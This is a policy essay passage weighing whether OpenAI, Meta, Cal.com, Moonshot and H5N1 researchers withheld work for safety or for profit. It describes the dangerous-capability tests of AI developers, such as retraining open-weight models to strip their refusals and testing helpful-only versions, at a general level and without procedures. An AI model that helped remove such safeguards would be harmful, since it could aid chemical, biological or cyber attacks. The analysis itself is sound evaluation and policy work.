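OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Readers could reasonably expect an open laboratory, although OpenAI did not guarantee that it would publish any particular result.

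OpenAI's launch statement, as it now appears on the company's website, says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published on launch day, reproduced the statement with the ending "as is possible safely". The older wording helps OpenAI's case because it shows that the founders publicly mentioned safety from the first day. But it concerned how widely AI should spread and did not indicate which research OpenAI might withhold.

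The founders had filed a certificate of incorporation three days earlier, which OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) reproduces. It says that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The word "seek" commits the corporation only to trying, and the certificate does not explain when open-sourcing is "applicable". On the form, which went to California's attorney general, OpenAI added that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI made a firmer commitment in its 2016 statement to the tax authority, where it promised to share software under open source licences and attached no safety condition.

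OpenAI did not promise in any of these documents to publish everything. But a donor or recruit who read them would have expected it to publish by default and to need a reason for any exception.

### What the founders told each other

The founders had discussed exceptions to openness before the launch. In a June 2015 email, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source. In a November email, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

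The emails also show how much the founders wanted their public message to attract recruits. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI often could not match its rivals' pay. In February 2016 its standard new offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one candidate earning $800,000 a year at Facebook worried about the pay cut. Recruits who accepted such cuts relied on what OpenAI had said about itself.

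On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a warning that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. It linked to a blog post about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that people have little time to correct mistakes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

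The public could not read this email until OpenAI published it eight years later, on 5 March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit. In the main text of its post, OpenAI (2024) ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. The company had not hidden the remark, which VentureBeat quoted from the released emails, but someone who read only the main text would have missed it.

The email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent its safety argument later to protect a product, because Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues when OpenAI had nothing to sell. But it also suggests that openness was partly a recruiting tool that he expected OpenAI to give up. Sharing work only while it helped with hiring would probably fail Ross's test, since few recruits would have accepted that condition.

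OpenAI soon began telling outsiders that its openness had limits. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a fact checker at Wired, saying that OpenAI might later decide not to share a dangerous technology immediately. On an early mission page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. OpenAI was drawing almost exactly the distinction between opportunistic reversal and principled updating.

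In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. At the time, it was still publishing most of its AI research. It also predicted that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It did not specify how dangerous a result had to be before OpenAI would withhold it, or who would decide. People who joined afterward had fair warning that OpenAI might withhold research for safety reasons, but the forecast did not cover keeping research from competitors.

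### GPT-2, step by step

OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a prompt with plausible prose, and about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. It published a technical paper, a model 8% of the size, and the code for generating text with it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI cited the Charter's forecast and described the decision as an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how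 many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release:

| 2019 | Largest model released | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
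| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

(OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would replicate the models, whether anyone was misusing them, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also gave research partners access to the larger models before releasing them to the public.

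OpenAI's partners found reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell showed people articles that a human had selected from GPT-2's output. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI reported this in August and said such results made it more cautious, though it released the 774-million-parameter model at the same time. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists.

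In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But the larger increase had come with the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public.

OpenAI's detector recognized text from the full model about 95% of the time, but the company thought a detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work in practice. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 texts are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the human and the machine texts. It would flag 95 machine texts and 495 human ones, so 84% of the flagged texts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to about 9%.

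By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of such use. This was useful evidence about the smaller models, which anyone could download. It was weaker evidence about the full model because few people had it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. By then, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in late August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had published their own model of the same size. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Withholding the model may have allowed time to study the hazard during the first six months, but it did little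 to contain the hazard in the last two or so.

Some people suspected that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and calling a model too dangerous to release does attract attention. OpenAI also created a profit-making subsidiary that year (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*), so it had something to gain from looking advanced. But it had no language model on sale, it reconsidered the decision after six months as promised, and it gave the model away after nine, which a company that wanted to keep GPT-2 for itself would not have done.

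### The argument over what GPT-2 taught

OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as excessive. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, it associated GPT-2 with an older view that highly capable AI would arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers should treat current systems with far more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI contrasted this with iterative deployment, its current approach of releasing steadily stronger systems and learning from each.

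Miles Brundage, a co-author of the May 2019 update who had since left the company, objected publicly. Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of it had depended on expecting a sudden jump. Brundage conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but said this did not show that the caution was disproportionate given what OpenAI knew at the time. Brundage also worried that OpenAI was now placing the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, so that a company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

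Brundage is right that the decision should be judged by what was known at the time, even if the risk turned out to be small. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use a model that wrote convincing prose, and finding out was worth a few months' delay.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Brundage's account. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

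### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published a detailed research paper that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, but it kept the weights instead of releasing them in stages as it had with GPT-2. Outsiders could use the model only through an interface on OpenAI's servers, and the company soon began charging for access. Murray and Andhov write that GPT-3's inner workings stayed secret, which is true of the weights but overstates how secret the architecture was.

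In June 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to its models through an interface instead of publishing them. The sales would help pay for its research, including its safety work. The models were so large that few organizations could run them, but the interface would let smaller businesses use them. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

The last reason is a sound safety argument, but there is no obvious point at which it would stop applying. OpenAI was working toward publishing GPT-2 and had to decide at each stage whether to continue. It could withhold GPT-3's weights indefinitely without making another decision, while earning money from the interface.

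OpenAI also changed how it described its mission. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the wording year by year, found that until 2021 the company said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". After that, its stated goal was to develop and deploy the technology itself.

OpenAI made a much broader reversal with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the model's technical report, it withheld the architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used, how it had assembled the training data, and the training method, citing both competition and safety. It planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency, but it did not commit to publishing the details later.

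Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason for the decision than safety. He said safety would matter more as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

By 2023 Sutskever was calling OpenAI's early openness a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 email, when he thought that sharing everything was definitely right at first and that OpenAI should close later. OpenAI can say that it always planned to become less open, or that it learned from experience that openness was wrong, but each account weakens the other. It should explain either why it did not plainly tell its first recruits about the plan or what it learned that changed its mind.

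Safety is a weaker reason for withholding GPT-4's technical details than for withholding its weights. Knowing how many parameters a model has does not help anyone write a phishing email. It mainly helps other developers build similar models. That could be dangerous if they are careless, but a company would also want to prevent it for commercial reasons.

### Open weights again

In August 2025, the year after Sutskever left the company, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. They were OpenAI's first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

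OpenAI's testing of the larger model suited a release that could not be undone. Its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker with the weights might. The retrained model still did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The researchers also compared it with existing open models and found that it might add slightly to what those could do in biology. This comparison gave a much better estimate of marginal risk than OpenAI had made for GPT-2.

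The timing suggests that competition mattered too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open-weight model that attracted users and developers around the world. Within two weeks Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, though not all of his colleagues agreed. No discovery about safety prompted that remark. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed and did not release the training data for its open ones.

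### What the Musk trial decided

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. Most of the case concerned OpenAI's move away from being a pure nonprofit, but openness was also at issue. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman had failed to open-source their technology as OpenAI's founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

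OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said in his opening statement that there was no record of any promise to Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sarah Eddy, another OpenAI lawyer, pointed out that Musk had founded his own AI company as a for-profit.

Both sides overstated what the documents show. The certificate said only that OpenAI would "seek" to open-source its technology "when applicable", so "required" is too strong. But Savitt denied only the most extreme version of the complaint. OpenAI could have broken a more limited promise even if it never promised to open-source everything.

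OpenAI has also removed the words about open source from its certificate. KTVU's *Live updates* from the closing arguments date the change to 2022 and say OpenAI made it to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. If that is right, OpenAI withheld the weights of both GPT-2 and GPT-3 while the original wording was still in force, then removed that wording instead of relying on its qualifier, "when applicable".

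On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had made or broken a binding promise about open source.

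OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late because any harm to him had happened before certain dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, The American Bazaar reported. Musk testified that he first lost confidence in his co-founders and only in late 2022 thought they were betraying their promise, according to PBS. By then OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for about two years. When an organization reverses an openness commitment gradually and in public, people who wait until they are sure may be unable to sue over the early steps.

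Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's verdict. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realized that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove that OpenAI made a promise and broke it.

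### Principle or profit

The best evidence that OpenAI acted on principle comes from before it had a product. Its founders discussed safety exceptions privately in 2015 and 2016, and they warned the public about them on the mission page and in the Charter. In Holton's terms, they formed their reasons before the temptation arrived. They were also right that AI would become dangerous enough to justify some secrecy, since open models can now build cyberattacks. OpenAI has even withheld things it could hardly have sold, including the methods behind the cryptographic weaknesses it announced in December 2026.

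OpenAI's secrecy grew along with its commercial interests, which is evidence of opportunism. It gave only safety reasons for withholding GPT-2, and it released the model within nine months. It listed revenue first among its reasons for keeping GPT-3's weights private. By GPT-4, its chief scientist said competition was a stronger reason for withholding than safety. The private remark about recruitment also fits the problem of time inconsistency.

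This pattern does not prove much by itself, because OpenAI's models became more dangerous as they became more valuable. OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 is stronger evidence. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a far more capable model, so publishing GPT-3's weights after that would have added almost no danger. OpenAI still did not publish them. There may be ordinary reasons, such as little demand for an obsolete model or legal worries about its training data. But if OpenAI had withheld the weights only for safety, it should at least have reconsidered once that reason no longer applied, and said what it concluded.

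OpenAI could answer that competition is itself a safety concern. In its Charter, it worried that the final stage of AI development would become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and might have had less time to do so if rivals had known how to build the model. But in the Charter, OpenAI proposed to deal with a race by ceasing to compete with any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first, and helping it instead. Guarding trade secrets to stay ahead is a different remedy, which would also serve any company's commercial interests.

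Withholding GPT-2 was probably principled updating, and a reasonable decision on the evidence of February 2019. OpenAI openly gave mixed reasons for closing GPT-3, and nobody outside the company can say whether the safety reason alone would have been enough. The secrecy about how it built GPT-4 is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI had told the public that it would not keep information private for private benefit. Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for that secrecy, so it is doubtful that OpenAI would have withheld those details without competitors.

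## Meta and Cal.com: closing models and code that had been open

In April 2026, Meta and Cal.com, both known for their openness, stopped publishing some of their work and cited safety as the reason. Meta had published the weights of its AI models for three years, but it launched a new model without releasing the weights. Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, stopped publishing the full source code of its product. In October, Meta released the weights of a later version, so outsiders can compare its reason for closing with its reason for reopening.

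### What Meta told developers

Meta released the first of its Llama models in February 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended releasing models openly in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He told developers that open models would free them from suppliers who could change a model, alter the terms or stop serving them. He added that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

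Zuckerberg expected open models to be safer than closed ones, partly because more people could examine them. But he accepted that Meta had to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. He thought the starting point should be the model's marginal risk, meaning whether it could do more harm than information anyone could quickly find with a search engine. In an interview a few months earlier, he had said that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it built and would hold a model back if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

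Developers therefore had good reason to build on Llama, but not to count on every later model being open. Zuckerberg had warned against depending on a closed supplier and offered Meta's models as the alternative. In Ross's terms, that offer comes close to an implicit promise, with an exception for dangerous models.

A year later Zuckerberg gave the exception more prominence. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. The statement gave developers more than eight months' notice. But Zuckerberg did not name a hazard or a level of danger at which Meta would stop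 open-sourcing its models, so nobody could later check whether a model had reached that level.

### The safety finding on Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It was the company's first AI model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, and the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of the labs, said that safety checks had made the model unsuitable for open release. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The software developer Osmani wrote that many people felt the closure as a loss, but thought that competition, safety and regulation gave Meta reasons for caution.

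Meta published the detailed evidence 20 days after the launch, in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta rates a model "high risk" if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario that might end in catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills learning to carry out complex work with dangerous chemicals or pathogens. Before safeguards, Muse Spark reached that level in chemistry and biology. The scores were too high to rule out that the model would enable an attack, though Meta had not shown that it would.

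Muse Spark was much more capable than Meta's earlier open releases. On a test of practical virology problems, it scored 49.7%, compared with 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, whose weights anyone could download. Both models scored above the expert baseline, Muse Spark by a wide margin.

Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk moderate or lower, and the model completed none of ten simulated attacks that required moving through several machines. Meta gave the same rating to the risk of people losing control of the model. The safety case for withholding the weights therefore rests on chemical and biological risks.

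To make Muse Spark safe enough for its chatbot, Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that detect persistent misuse and suspicious patterns over time. The finished product refused 98% of the harmful requests in a biology test. With these safeguards, Meta reduced the rating to "moderate or lower".

This supports Wang's explanation. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and Meta cannot monitor what happens on other people's computers. A model that is acceptable as a hosted service can therefore be too dangerous to release for download.

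However, Meta's assessment assumed that users had no access to the weights, so it did not include attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes. As the nearest substitute, Meta ran its most sensitive tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training. Those tests give a rough idea of what an attacker could get by removing the safeguards, though an attacker could also add new abilities.

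### How well the finding fits the closure

Those sensitive tests covered 44 tasks that might stop somebody from carrying out a chemical or biological attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half of the available points on average. For comparison, Meta ran the same tests on three open-weight models, which it did not name. The strongest did almost exactly as well as Muse Spark:

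| Area | Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 44 | 30 | 29 |

(In its text Meta gives Muse Spark's biological result as 53%, but no whole number of tasks out of 16 produces that figure. Its chart shows 8 out of 16.)

Meta treated the differences among the open models as a sign that its tests were well calibrated. The comparison also suggests that Muse Spark's weights would have added little to what attackers could already download. Zuckerberg had made this marginal risk the starting point in 2024. Attackers might not even have needed to remove any safeguards, since Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, refused only 21% of harmful biology requests, while Meta's chatbot refused 98% of the same requests.

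The table doesn't prove that release would have been harmless. A count of passes doesn't show how good each answer was, and Muse Spark did better in chemistry. Meta ran the tests without giving the model internet access or other tools, and having them would probably have raised the scores. Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Meta worked with external specialists on the tests, and a separate group of consultants reviewed some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offers some of the refusal tests on request. But outsiders can't rerun the 44 tasks, which Meta had good reason to keep secret because they describe how to make and use weapons. Meta may also have had good reason not to name the open models, since naming them would have told attackers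 which one to download.

The way Meta made the decision is harder to defend. The key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk ratings were the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer, who was responsible for making the model succeed, also helped judge how dangerous it was and then gave the public explanation for closing it.

The finding was specific enough to justify a delay. Meta's model was much stronger in biology than anything it had released before, and Meta had not yet tested what an attacker could do with the weights. A few months of testing would have done developers little harm compared with the harm from a mistaken release, which could not be undone. The case for permanent closure was much weaker, because a comparable open model already existed. Meta could also have released a smaller model in the meantime, giving developers part of what they expected.

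### Meta's competitive position

Meta also had commercial reasons to close Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Llama had given Meta influence among developers, but rivals earned more by selling access to their models. Meta had spent heavily on its new labs and wanted the Muse models to power an assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. It also said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing (Fortune, 2026), which would be an advance worth protecting from competitors.

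By August, Meta was also offering outside developers access to Muse Spark through its own interface. This weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness did not compete with Meta's business. Outsiders had more reason than two years earlier to suspect Meta of seeking private gain.

But commercial pressure could also push Meta toward openness. Muse Spark trailed its rivals in coding and in longer autonomous tasks, and its July successor still trailed them on one coding measure, as Fortune reported. A company with the second- or third-best product may gain more by giving it away than by selling it. When Meta returned to open models in August, Nolan thought it might be trying to regain momentum, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the move as a new start for a struggling strategy. If a weak market position can explain both the closure and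 the reopening, it is poor evidence about whether safety influenced either decision.

### Glimmer, and then the weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models distilled from the larger Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the description published with one of the models, rates that model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Releasing the small models while withholding the large one is consistent with a real concern about dangerous abilities. But it is also consistent with an ordinary business strategy of giving away a cheap product and charging for a better one, so it isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

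The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes his view that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed". He asked the US government to remove obstacles that made it harder for American developers to compete with Chinese ones. Meta also announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, within weeks.

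On 15 October, six months after saying that safety checks stood in the way of opening Muse Spark, Meta released the weights of a more advanced version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identified the model as version 1.2.

This could be a principled delay. Meta had said in April that it hoped to open later versions, and before releasing the weights it gave the model additional safety training because people would be able to download it. Other developers had also published stronger open models during those months, so Muse Spark's weights probably added less to the danger in October than they would have in April.

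Meta's explanation doesn't settle whether that is what happened. Meta said that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", and it published detailed results with the weights. But a hostile user can remove safety training, and the announcement doesn't mention Meta trying to do so. OpenAI had tried this before releasing gpt-oss. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had rated the previous version "high risk" before safeguards, the same rating as in April. Outsiders therefore need to know whether version 1.2 was less dangerous without its safeguards, its safeguards were harder to remove, or Meta had decided to accept more risk.

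The timing makes that information more important. Meta promised the release in August and reported in October that the model had passed. It may have finished much of the testing before it made the promise, but a company that has publicly committed to a release is under pressure to find the model safe. Meta also published the weights before its full evaluation report, which it said would be available soon. A late report mattered less in April, because Meta could still have changed or withdrawn its chatbot, but it could not recall the published weights if someone later found a mistake in the October evaluation.

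The April closure was a reasonable precaution, but safety was probably not the whole motive. Meta's explanation would have been much more convincing if the company had stated in April which test the model had to pass before release, then reported the result in October. Instead, outsiders have only Meta's two conclusions, each of which suited the company's strategy at the time.

### Cal.com and code that AI can search

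Cal.com closed source code instead of model weights, and the hazard was attacks on its booking software rather than criminal use of it. The company was concerned that AI can scan published code for security flaws, which attackers could then use against the service and the people who book through it. It kept a reduced version open and said it hoped to reopen the rest.

The concern arose in the same month that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A company that had long relied on volunteers to find flaws before criminals did could reasonably ask whether this still worked when an AI model could read all its code in an afternoon.

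Critics answered that closing the code protects little. Cal.com cannot recall the copies people already have, and most software changes gradually. If the company rewrote a fifth of its code each year, an attacker with an old copy could still read about four-fifths of what runs on Cal.com's servers a year after the closure, including any unfixed flaws. Attackers can also probe a running service without seeing its code, and they can study any current code that the reduced open version shares with the commercial product.

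Closing the code also shuts out people who could help defend it. The AI tools that find flaws for attackers can also find them for Cal.com, its customers and independent researchers, but after the closure only the company and those it admits can search the new code. Whether this is a net loss depends on how many flaws outsiders were reporting, because Cal.com now has to replace their work.

The critics also argued that closing the code serves the business. Open code lets customers run the software themselves instead of paying Cal.com, and it can help a competitor build a rival service. Closing the code reduces both problems whether or not it makes anybody safer. As with Meta, this benefit doesn't establish whether the company acted for business or safety reasons.

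Cal.com's defence is stronger for new code than for code it had already published, because closure makes new flaws harder to find but does nothing about flaws in old copies. Those copies do become less useful to attackers as the product changes. Attackers who have to probe a service from outside also need more time and leave more traces than those who can study its code in private. To justify some secrecy, the company needed only enough protection to outweigh what users and contributors lost.

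That is difficult to show when a milder measure was available. Cal.com could have scanned each new version with AI, updated its own servers, and published the code some weeks or months later. Updating the servers first matters because attackers can work backward from a published fix to the flaw, as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox. A company that runs its own service can avoid much of this risk by installing a fix before anyone outside can read it. Attackers could still search the code once it was published, and customers who run their own copies would need the fixes early, but researchers and users would keep most of the access they had.

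Cal.com says it hopes to reopen its code but, like Meta in April, has not tied that hope to a condition outsiders can check. If AI scanning is the obstacle, the company could, for example, commit to reopening after several consecutive releases in which independent AI scans find no serious flaw. Without such a condition, it can keep its code closed for as long as that is profitable while still saying it hopes to reopen.

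Closing the code affects the people who relied on it in different ways. A business running its own copy can continue using it under the old licence, but somebody now has to maintain it. A volunteer who contributed improvements can still use them in the last open version, but can no longer expect later work built on them to be public.

### Removing the hazard instead of the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot took a milder approach to the danger of hacking. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

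Moonshot's filter removed only about a sixth of the increase in the score. The score rose by 48 points over the previous model and would have risen by 57.5 without the filter. The filter doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of what the test required.

The filter also gives defenders a less capable model, including security teams testing their own networks. An attacker with enough skill and money can retrain the model on the missing material, so the filter works best against people who would use the model unmodified. In exchange, everyone else kept an open model that was still the best available on Raschka's general index a month later.

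Whether this is better than withholding the weights depends on how much danger remains. Suppose an unfiltered release would bring 40 units of benefit, and filtering would cost 2 of them and prevent a sixth of the harm:

| Harm without the filter | Release unfiltered | Release filtered | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +10 | +13 | 0 |
| 60 | −20 | −12 | 0 |

A less restrictive measure is preferable only if it leaves an acceptable risk. In the first case, the filter is the best choice, and withholding the weights would waste 13 units. In the second, the filter makes a bad release less bad, but the developer should withhold the model until it finds a better remedy.

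Muse Spark shows how hard it can be to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Meta filtered the training data and credited this, along with safety training and other safeguards, for the model's refusals, but the helpful-only version still reached "high risk". Because so much biological knowledge is dual-use, removing everything dangerous would make a model much less useful for medicine.

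Alibaba, another Chinese company with a long record of open releases, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing its weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) presented the launch as a competitive move and reported Alibaba's claim that the model performs nearly as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. This was less of a reversal than Muse Spark because Alibaba had already withheld the weights of earlier Max models, including Qwen3-Max, while releasing many other Qwen models openly. Developers therefore had little reason to expect the weights of this one. A company that keeps its best model closed from the start can do so for profit without breaking its word, and doesn't need to justify the decision on safety grounds.

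## Biology: influenza papers, a toxin sequence and genomic data

Most biologists who withhold results have no products to protect, unlike Meta and Cal.com when they stopped publishing, so commercial gain is less likely to explain their decisions. They also work under a strong norm of openness, since journals expect authors to describe their work fully enough for others to repeat it. Between 2008 and 2013, scientists and officials decided against full openness in three well-known cases, and each time the material later became public.

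### The call to redact two influenza papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2012 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. In 2011 two research teams found that modified versions of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted one team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted the other's to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

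White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, as Ehrlich recounts in *H5N1* (2014), and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists, lawyers and public health experts, for advice. The board had no legal authority to stop or change the papers, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

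On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later said at a hearing that the members had unanimously opposed full publication but were split over recommending redacted versions (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

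The members explained their reasons in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They considered the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" and knew of no earlier recommendation like theirs in the life sciences. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted to release the idea and withhold the data, because they thought the public could get much of the benefit from the warning alone. To start preparing, governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but not how to make it do so.

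The journals held the papers back. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

### Why nobody could share the missing details

The board wanted flu researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the details privately. In December the US government said it was working on a way to do this, but by the end of March it still had none.

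In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They saw no practical way to decide who should receive the details and who should control access, or to share the details with laboratories in many countries without a leak. They also doubted that redaction would protect much, because both teams had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

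Export law also made selective sharing harder. Governments often exempt openly published research from export controls, but can require a licence to send restricted technical information abroad. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), who were journal editors and current or former board members, recall that these rules helped force a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ken Berns, another board member, gave a more mundane reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "no agency was willing to take it on".

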